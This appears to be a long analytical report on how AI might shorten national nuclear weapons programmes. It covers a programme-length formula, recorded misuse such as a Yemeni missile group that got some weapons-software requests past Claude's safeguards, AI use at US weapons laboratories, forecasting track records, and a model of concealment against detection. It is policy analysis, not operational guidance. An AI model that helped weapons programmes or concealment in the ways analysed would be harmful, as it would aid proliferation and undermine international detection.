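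|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.6 | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.0 years |

Both shares are illustrative. Nobody has measured f for a real programme, and it probably differs a lot between states. The one rough figure, Pakistan's possible saving of 22%, corresponds to an f of about 0.25 if s is 10. That saving comes from avoiding just one mistake in one programme, so the total share of knowledge work could have been much larger.

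Once AI is fairly capable, further improvement matters less than the value of f. In the table, going from a tenfold speed-up to an unlimited one saves at most another 0.6 years, while switching between the two shares changes programme length by about three years. A forecaster could therefore predict AI progress perfectly and still be badly wrong about programme length. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) lists several things a state needs besides knowledge work, including fissile material, processing plants, money, building and test sites, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The list does not show how long each one takes.

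The number of years saved also depends on how long the programme would have taken without AI. With f at 0.3 and s at 10, AI would shorten a 17-year programme by 4.6 years, but the three-year programme that Reed and Stillman imagine for an industrialised state by only about ten months.

Only work on the critical path counts towards f. Livermore's young physicists took three years to design a weapon on paper. If a ten-year programme had to wait for such a design, those three years alone would make f 0.3. If the designers finished while the enrichment plant was still being built, their work would add nothing to f.

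### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the chain of tasks that determines the programme's length will still do so after AI has shortened it. Suppose 60% of a ten-year programme is knowledge work, and building the production plant takes seven years alongside it. The formula gives 4.6 years, but the programme can't finish before the plant does, so AI would save at most three years instead of 5.4.

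Another assumption is that AI does not speed up physical work. Allison and Herzog expect AI to combine with 3D printing and other automated manufacturing. If these speed up everything outside knowledge work by a factor of m, the new length is the old one multiplied by (1 − f)/m + f/s. With f at 0.3 and s at 10, doubling the speed of the physical work cuts the ten-year programme from 7.3 years to 3.8. No further improvement in knowledge work could save nearly as much time. Montgomery is doubtful about 3D printing because it needs considerable tacit knowledge and its own machinery, and he found no evidence that it had yet raised the risk of proliferation. Political delays would remain in any case, because faster machines do not speed up government decisions.

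AI could also prevent failures, which the formula treats as fixed. In the example with f at 0.3, suppose that four of the seven years of physical work went on two failed two-year attempts at production. A model that found the faults in advance would save all four years without making any physical task faster. Together with the tenfold speed-up of knowledge work, this would cut the programme to 3.3 years. This possibility matters for a record like Iraq's, because repeated failure can make a lack of knowledge look like a shortage of material.

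If a model's bad advice leads engineers to pursue the wrong approach and doubles the time knowledge work takes, s is 0.5 and the same ten-year programme takes 13 years. Khan's customers had similar trouble with the plans he sold them.

The formula applies only to programmes that produce a weapon. Six of the ten programmes that began in 1970 or later ended without one. If AI helped even a few such programmes succeed, it could increase the number of nuclear-armed states without shortening the average successful programme.

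## Recorded uses of AI in weapons work

History and formulas give only indirect evidence of what AI might do for a weapons programme. Direct evidence began to appear in 2025 and 2026, from AI companies that caught people misusing their models and from American weapons laboratories that adopted commercial models for their own research. None of it concerns a state trying to build its first nuclear weapon.

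### A missile group in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involves a group in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles with a hypersonic version. The Iran-backed Houthi movement controls that territory, according to the Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026).

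The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once and divided the work among them as the head of a small engineering team would. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, but it had only a limited view of the programme. It does not report whether the software caused the failure or how far the two larger missiles got. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, so the work may have continued where Anthropic could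 not see it.

The uplift in this case is also unknown, because nobody knows how the group would have done with a search engine and open-source software. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects more such cases because AI spreads expertise. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, compared using a phone as a guidance system to a group project for second-year undergraduates. That may be fair for a small rocket, but hardly for a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's account partly supports Robinson, because in all four of its cases of weapons development, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude may therefore have done more to save the group labour than to give it an ability it lacked.

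### Why missile software is a poor guide to nuclear work

Missiles belong to the delivery stage of a nuclear programme, and software is only part of a missile. AI is best suited to that part because models are better at programming than at almost anything else, much of the necessary code is public, and a simulation shows within minutes whether a change has worked. The Yemeni group could fire a rocket, watch it fail and start on the next version the same day. A nuclear programme gets feedback much more slowly, and a state with material for only one or two weapons cannot risk many failures.

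*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also reports Anthropic's tests of models on similar work. In one test, each model wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle and could revise it after every flight. Across nine settings, Claude Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20% of 540 launches, Claude Mythos 5 on 10%, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1.6%. Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs had been taken, so a model's rank on one military task is a poor guide to its rank on another, and probably a worse guide to its rank on nuclear engineering. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, even on these weapons, which are much simpler than nuclear ones.

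The scores compare models of roughly the same generation, so they don't measure the rate of progress. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has come closest to describing that rate publicly. In an interview in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), he said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving the software on a missile, which indicates that they improved but not how fast.

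### The absence of a nuclear case

Anthropic sorts the misuse it found into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and competitors copying its models. Nuclear weapons are not among them. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, covert influence operations and the targeting of people online. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is about cyberattacks. A search found no developer report of anyone using a model for nuclear weapons work.

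This absence of public cases is only weak evidence that states are not using AI in this way, because few states are trying to build a first nuclear weapon at any time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three states were secretly doing so with the help of AI. If each had a one-in-five chance of using a monitored American service, and the company had a one-in-four chance of catching the work and publishing the case, each state would have a 5% chance of appearing in a public report. There would be an 86% chance (0.95³) that none of them appeared. The public record would probably look much the same whether secret programmes were using AI or not.

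Anthropic could improve the evidence by publishing how many real conversations its nuclear classifier has flagged and what reviewers concluded about them. It did something similar for research in general when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that is more useful to a forecaster than a few striking cases because it gives some idea of how common worrying cases are.

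In one of the conventional cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft documents and automate clerical work. Anthropic did not measure the time saved. Nuclear programmes also involve a great deal of paperwork, so AI could speed up their acquisition stage even without help on nuclear physics.

### Language models in American weapons laboratories

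Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design US nuclear weapons for the NNSA, used AI before chatbots existed. Lawrence Livermore formed its Vidya project in 2019 to bring together several machine learning efforts. The project's aims included making the design process more efficient and better informing decisions about the stockpile.

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory planned to move to a classified network. By August, OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado for researchers from all the NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* lists research on plutonium ageing as one use of the machine.

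According to excerpts in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on LessWrong, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought o3's parameters to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The journalist Keating (2026) reported in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that demand was "immediately overwhelming", and that Grider, whom Keating interviewed, was surprised by how fast people became dependent on the model. This does not show how much time the model saved, since people can come to depend on a tool that makes them only slightly faster. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so the US government, the best-placed user in the world, had a leading model on a classified machine within about four months. It therefore gets access to a capability soon after a model first has it.

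Much less is public about Claude at Livermore. Anthropic lists introducing Claude there among its past projects with the Energy Department, but doesn't report results or say whether weapons designers use it. The company's newer, multi-year partnership with the department covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. It includes plans for AI agents and tools that connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic says the partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

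### The Genesis Mission

That partnership is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental facilities with AI. Most of what the department has announced is civilian. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the mission is a $5 billion effort and that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In December 2026 Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, said that the department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network of them (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*).

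In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, writes that the mission will also help improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. Williams wants the United States to be able to field new kinds of nuclear weapon quickly, but says that developing a warhead still takes years and that no single solution is likely to change that. These are plans, and Williams does not report that AI has shortened the development of any warhead.

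Williams also argues that an outsider would get nothing useful just by telling an AI system to design a nuclear weapon. The laboratories use a commercial model with safeguards configured for national security work, on classified computers with no connection to outside networks. Those precautions keep the laboratories' own results inside the government but do not limit what another state could do with a different model and its own engineers.

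### The one measured saving

The Genesis Mission's first demonstration was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) says that the laboratories developed it seven times faster and 15 times more cheaply than traditional manufacturing would allow. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, which would normally take about two years.

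Two years is 4.8 times as long as five months, not seven times. The NNSA may have been timing a different part of the work, but it does not explain its figure. Sandia dates the start of the project to October, a month before the executive order that created the Genesis Mission, so at least some of the credit belongs to work already under way.

The laboratories made the comparison themselves. Sandia's project leader, Daniel Turner, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the laboratory has data from similar projects to compare with. Neither Sandia nor the NNSA has published those data, and no outside body appears to have checked them.

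AI was only one of the changes the team made. According to SIGNAL Media, the team connected an OpenAI model to its simulation software, and the model ran simulations, compared the results and gave the engineers a choice of designs. Engineers normally set up each case by hand. The team also 3D-printed the vehicle's structure in less than a week, which Turner says would have taken "forever" with standard manufacturing.

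The formula for programme length gives a limit on AI's share of the saving. If the whole saving had come from AI speeding up knowledge work, all the other work would have had to fit into the five months at its usual pace. Knowledge work would then have made up at least 19 of the usual 24 months, or 79%. That seems high for a project that involved making and testing hardware, so 3D printing probably accounts for a good part of the saving. The engineers told SIGNAL Media that they also had difficulty getting laboratories in different places to share design files, which neither AI nor 3D printing solves.

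Aires Tide was a good choice for a demonstration because it has no nuclear components and Sandia National Laboratories describes it as a concept demonstrator, not for production. A real warhead has to be safe and work reliably for decades, and proving that takes time. The 19 months saved also can't be subtracted from the length of a new state's programme, because a shortage of fissile material might be holding it up throughout.

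The result may still understate what AI could do now. SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which probably means o3. The longest time horizon has grown more than tenfold since that model's release. A team that repeated the project with a current model could probably give it more of the design work, but would still have to print and fly the vehicle.

### Other nuclear-armed states

A search found no comparable public account of language models in nuclear weapons design from Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Any of them could be using AI so without announcing it. The United States has particular reasons to publicise its work, since Williams presents the ability to field new weapons quickly as a way to discourage rivals.

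The evidence about China is indirect. One of the people Anthropic caught was building software for electronic warfare, and the company linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude. Chinese military researchers are therefore already using language models for conventional weapons, partly on systems that no American company can monitor. The country's nuclear laboratories have probably at least tried language models too.

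### Biases in misuse reports

Companies can report only the misuse they can see. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with the developer, and since such models trail the best ones by only some months, a careful user gives up little capability by doing so. A state with a secret nuclear programme has strong reasons to work this way, so misuse reports probably over-represent people who are careless or lack the computers to run a good model themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misuse seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves several models, so even a company that catches someone may see only part of the work.

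Anthropic reports that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included some from a person Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, and some from a technician working with data from a Russian defence agency. Both thought they were using Chinese models, and no American company would have known about them if their requests had not been forwarded.

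The number of cases is also a bad measure of pace. Conventional weapons are a new category in Anthropic's reports since November 2025, and the company has since added programs to detect weapons work. If its next report contains twice as many cases, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or both. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a random sample. Almost all of them involved its less capable models, which makes them weak evidence of what its strongest models could do for a weapons team.

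Companies may have commercial reasons for what they publish. WDBO notes that Anthropic's report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced they were resigning over safety. A report like this can make a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. But Anthropic also had to disclose that people used its product to work on missiles, which is awkward to tell investors, so it is hard to guess which way the report is biased, if at all.

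### What experts gain and what a newcomer would gain

The weapons laboratories depend on public money, and Genesis is a large new source of it. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes Gil disputing reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Officials in that position will want to announce successes, and they would probably never issue a press release about a project in which using AI wasted six months. The savings the laboratories publish are therefore likely to be near the top of the range they have achieved.

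Even an accurate figure from these laboratories would be hard to apply elsewhere. In the Aires Tide project, the AI model ran the laboratories' existing simulation software on some of the fastest computers in the world, and experienced engineers chose among the results. A state with no weapons programme could use the same AI model, which could save the laboratories months, but it would first have to create much of that software. It would also have no data from past nuclear tests with which to check the software or verify the model's answers.

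A less experienced team could also gain more from AI than American designers do, because AI might let it do something it could not do before, whereas American designers can only get faster. A latent state, which has trained engineers but no secret test data, could see gains like either group's. No public record describes such a state using AI for nuclear weapons work.

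## Expert surveys and forecasts, and their record

There is no public record of a new nuclear programme using AI, but forecasters can still ask specialists what they expect. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine specialists' judgements, usually through interviews, questionnaires and group discussion. In a forecasting tournament, many people give numerical probabilities or dates, which the organisers later compare with what happened.

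According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about half of the 170 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions. Participants answered alone before debating in online groups, so that a confident speaker could not influence anyone's first answer.

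Organisers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, while one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. One score means little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but scores over many questions show whose probabilities deserve trust. Nobody can score a statement that AI "could assist" with a task, because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

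### What weapons specialists expect

The fullest study of expert opinion on AI and nuclear weapons is by Bajema and Zarka (2025), funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The year-long study began with a literature review and interviews. Bajema and Zarka then sent specialists about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, some answered on a scale of agreement and others open-ended. At a workshop, people from government, universities and industry discussed the answers and worked through scenarios for the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka favoured specialists who advise or support governments because they considered much of the published work speculative.

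Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. If 60% of a random sample of that size agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be 15 to 21 percentage points, so fewer than half of all specialists might agree with it. This sample was not random. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, and respondents could skip questions outside their field.

The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They thought it speeds up many parts of a weapons programme but helps those who already have expertise and resources more than it helps beginners.

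Most experts thought that specialised AI models trained on technical data could help with simulation and calculation in weapons design if good data were available. They expected less from generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, especially for specialised or classified designs. On enrichment, they thought AI might help operators improve a process and find faults, but that scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit the benefit. They expected 3D printing and robotics to gradually improve manufacturing, but doubted that either would do much for the most sensitive components.

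Bajema and Zarka think this could change within the five to ten years their study covers. The developments they list are capable robots, models that advance science by themselves, better datasets, digitised weapons records, and combinations of AI with 3D printing that could make up for missing hands-on skill. Models have since advanced science by themselves in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the study came out. The respondents were also judging much weaker models. GPT-5, released a month before the study, had a time horizon about a seventeenth as long as today's longest. Bajema and Zarka recommend reassessing often, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the survey.

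The study gives no probabilities and no dates for particular abilities. An "accelerator" could save a programme two months or five years, and respondents who agreed on the word may have had very different numbers in mind. The finding is useful for deciding which actors to worry about, but not for estimating the speed-up factor s in the formula for programme length or when a given value of s will apply.

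### Expert exercises on terrorism

The Frontier Model Forum held workshops on AI and nuclear security in 2025 and published its findings in January 2026. Its specialists expected AI to intensify existing threats to civil nuclear sites more than to create new ones. They worried about models that collect scattered public information, help plan attacks or deceive staff, and noted that all three abilities also threaten other infrastructure.

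This resembles Bajema and Zarka's conclusion but is not fully independent support for it. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation co-hosted the workshops and published the Bajema and Zarka study, so both may have drawn on some of the same people. The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary, and like the survey, they include no probabilities.

The Belfer Center published nine predictions about terrorism in October 2026. Events could prove them wrong, but they cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Leaving out nuclear weapons makes sense in a paper about terrorists, but it means the most testable expert predictions have no bearing on a state's weapons programme.

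### The record on AI progress

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI and nuclear weapons, so the best available check is how well people have predicted AI and nuclear proliferation separately.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

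Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the actual results, although the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. The table compares some of these results with Todd's.

| What people predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
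| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
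| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at the end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 60% | 72.6% |

One group predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected a lower score a year later. The size of the error varies greatly between forecasters, so one can't correct every expert's predicted date by the same number of years.

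Todd's misses are also less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new. If others reasoned the same way, most of the table's large errors come from the same surprise. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones six years before ChatGPT, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". The tendency to underestimate AI progress may therefore be recent, and it could reverse if progress slows.

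Todd also blames a misreading of low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a model can look hopeless at a task shortly before it becomes good at it. A specialist who tries a model on a nuclear problem and gets a poor answer could easily make this mistake.

Forecasters underestimated what models could do, but most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A weapons programme depends both on what models can do and on how much the wider economy changes.

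### Professional forecasters of AI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, specializes in forecasting advanced AI and revises its forecasts in public. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave an earlier forecast for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because he used a shorter doubling time for AI time horizons and lowered the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. As with nuclear tasks, the choice of required horizon mattered as much as the trend.

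In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. The November revision was much larger. Until then, even the most bullish member of the group had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029, and all of them now expect it in 2027. Their August model was badly wrong within three months. Its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report on Anthropic.

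An unbiased forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go later as earlier. Three in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so these revisions alone are weak evidence that the group still underestimates the pace of progress. The 4% is stronger evidence that its ranges were too narrow. Other people's ranges are too narrow as well. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it was.

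Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Taken literally, those tasks would include the desk work of reactor engineers and weapons physicists, so this is the closest thing to a dated forecast of AI's nuclear ability from people who publish their reasoning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the inference from automated AI research to rapid progress in other fields. METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and sceptics have long argued that progress elsewhere will be delayed by the need for data that an AI company can't generate on its own computers. Nuclear engineering is one such field. Anyone who accepts Tadepalli's objection can believe that AI research will be automated in 2027 and still expect AI to help with weapons design or enrichment only years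 later.

### The record on AI in biology

The only forecasts about AI and a weapon of mass destruction that have been checked against outcomes are in biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach particular abilities. Most did not expect it to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years late.

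The median specialist among the same participants estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists.

A later survey by the institute shows the opposite error. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices tried to complete three core tasks.

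| Group | Predicted success with AI | Predicted success with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no benefit on this measure. Virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them could be chance. Superforecasters came closest, despite being among the worst at predicting AI's own progress. They seem to predict human performance better than model scores.

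The two surveys together also raise doubts about conditional forecasts. When Parry and colleagues asked about the same kind of epidemic in 2028, o3 had already matched the virologists, so if the earlier answers held, the median forecast should have been about 1.5%. It was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once respondents learned the trial's results. The surveys had different participants, and the later one defined an epidemic slightly more broadly, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it suggests that people can find an ability more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has arrived and nothing much has happened.

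Nuclear specialists answering a survey could be wrong about both the timing of AI advances and their effects. They might predict that a model able to do a designer's calculations is a decade away and would transform proliferation, only for it to arrive in two years and change less than they expected.

### The record on nuclear proliferation

Forecasters have mostly overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. According to the dates in Hymans's list of programmes, there were five in 1970 and seven in 1975. In 2004 a United Nations panel warned of a possible "cascade of proliferation", but only North Korea has built a nuclear weapon since then. Six states have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning, and South Africa later gave its weapons up, so nine states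 have them today.

Kennedy said his warning would come true unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. The non-proliferation treaty opened for signature five years later, and the United States pressed several allies to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. A warning that leads people to prevent the outcome will look wrong afterwards even if it was reasonable at the time. His numbers were also fairly plausible as a count of states that could have built a weapon, but he was wrong to expect that most of them would.

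Statistical models have not solved this problem. In a 2009 article, "The Perils of Predicting Proliferation," Montgomery and the political scientist Scott Sagan urged caution about using such models to guide policy. Because there are so few cases of proliferation, a model can fit the past ones well and still be wrong about the next state.

Today's forecasts may still be too high. By Hymans's dates, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have succeeded in building nuclear weapons since 1975, a rate of about 0.06 a year. If new nuclear states appeared at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in five years would be 1 − e^(−0.06 × 5), or about 26%. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave at least a 40% chance that there would be ten or more nuclear states by 2030. They may have had good reasons to expect more than the historical rate, but so did Kennedy, whose forecast was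 too high.

### Forecasting AI and proliferation together

People have recently underestimated AI progress, and they have long overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. A forecast that depends on both, such as whether AI will help a new state build a nuclear weapon by 2035, could be a bad guide to policy even if these errors cancel out.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model will be able to help materially with weapons design by 2030, a 30% chance that some state will then start a programme and use it, and a 50% chance that the programme will finish by 2035. Multiplying these gives 3%. If the true figures are 60%, 10% and 50%, the product is still 3%, so a government that saw only the product could not tell the two situations apart. In the first, governments probably have years to prepare for the ability itself. In the second, the ability will probably arrive soon, and political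 restraint is what prevents a new nuclear state.

Forecasters should therefore estimate each step separately and adjust each estimate for that step's record. The biology surveys and Todd's scoring support giving early capability dates more weight than nuclear specialists would give them on their own. The laboratory trial suggests expecting less practical help from a given test score, at least for novices, and the history of proliferation gives reason to expect few states to start a programme. These adjustments can't be precise, because the AI record covers 18 months of unusually fast progress and the proliferation record includes only a handful of new nuclear states.

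Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps before they can be multiplied. If Allison and Herzog are right that AI could persuade some states that a bomb is feasible, the 10% probability of starting a programme should rise once the ability exists. The past record of restraint would then understate the risk, because leaders in that period knew that a programme would be long and might fail.

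AI systems might soon make such estimates cheaply and update them every week. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In the latest contest, however, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, and humans took the four highest individual places (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The margin between the two teams was far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander lists conditional questions, the kind that matter most here, among the remaining challenges.

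Even better forecasters, human or AI, would need outcomes to learn from. AI revenue and test scores are public within months, but whether an AI system materially helped a weapons team may stay classified for decades. Forecasters could therefore repeat the same mistake for years without finding out.

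## A mathematical model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog built a model in which AI can change both how often states start a weapons programme and how likely outsiders are to miss it. The model covers only secret programmes and treats them as a race between technology that helps a state build a weapon unseen and technology that helps outsiders detect it. Its main output, R(10), is the expected number of secret attempts that escape detection in ten years.

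The model's structure is more useful than its numbers. Its largest results depend on how often states try to build a weapon in secret and how many more would try if hiding became easier, and there is little evidence about either.

### How the model works

The index P(t) stands for a state's ability to evade detection with the help of AI, 3D printing, powerful computers and modelling software. D(t) stands for the world's ability to detect a secret programme with satellites, inspections, environmental samples and trade data. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

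RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, the starting year, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index is −30. Allison and Herzog chose these values to reflect a general view that detectors are well ahead.

P follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. The ceiling of 120 represents limits that better software can't remove, such as how much material a plant can process. D rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7, because governments and inspectors tend to improve their methods in bursts after a crisis.

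The gap between the two determines the chance of detection:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is close to 100% when detectors are far ahead and never falls below 10%, since bad luck can always expose a secret programme. Most of the change happens over a narrow range, with the chance falling from 89% when the index is −5 to 21% when it is +5.

States start secret attempts at a rate λ of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. To get R(10), the model multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection at each moment, and adds up the results over the decade:

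R(10) = ∫ λ × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 10

If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

### Three growth rates

Allison and Herzog consider three possible growth rates for AI, each calculated from a doubling time (the growth rate g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years).

| Case | g per year | Doubling time | Basis |
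|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 36 months | Spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 25 months | Moore's law for computer chips; the time between GPT-4 and o3 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 7 months | "Ray's Law" |

None of these rates measures how quickly it is becoming easier to hide a weapons programme. The slowest rate is based partly on satellite imagery, which mainly helps those trying to detect a programme. The 25-month figure is the time between the releases of GPT-4 and o3, and nobody showed that any relevant ability doubled in that time.

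The paper cites no source for Ray's Law. The name appears to come from Constellation Research's *Monday's Musings* (2025), an industry analyst's blog post that states that AI capabilities double every seven months but presents no measurements. The post also miscalculates the resulting two-year increase as 1,500%, when it is about 980%. The seven-month rate has better support in AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, which attributes it to METR's time horizons, measured mostly on coding tasks.

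P also grows more slowly than the doubling times suggest, because the ceiling slows it from the start. In the fastest case, it takes about nine months to double from 20 to 40. It can double only 2.6 times before it reaches 120.

### The slow case, step by step

With g at 0.23, enabling technology overtakes detection when P equals D. Between years 3 and 7, D is 55, so the crossing comes when

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

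Dividing 120 by 55 gives 2.18. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 5 gives e^(−0.23t) = 0.236. Taking the natural logarithm gives −0.23t = −1.44, so P overtakes D after 6.27 years. The upgrade in year 7 raises D to 59, but P has reached 60 by then. P stays ahead, and by year 10 it leads by 21 points.

Before the crossing, detectors catch nearly every attempt, but soon afterwards about nine in ten go undetected. R(10) is therefore roughly the number of years that remain after the crossing multiplied by 0.045 (0.05 attempts a year times 0.9). In the slow case, 3.73 years remain, which gives 0.17, the figure that Allison and Herzog report. This means a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

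The same shortcut comes close to all their results that assume a constant rate of attempts. In those cases, the model mostly converts a crossing date into a number of attempts.

### Results with temptation and heavy investment

Two further assumptions change the results. The first is that easier concealment tempts more states to try. Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise with the index:

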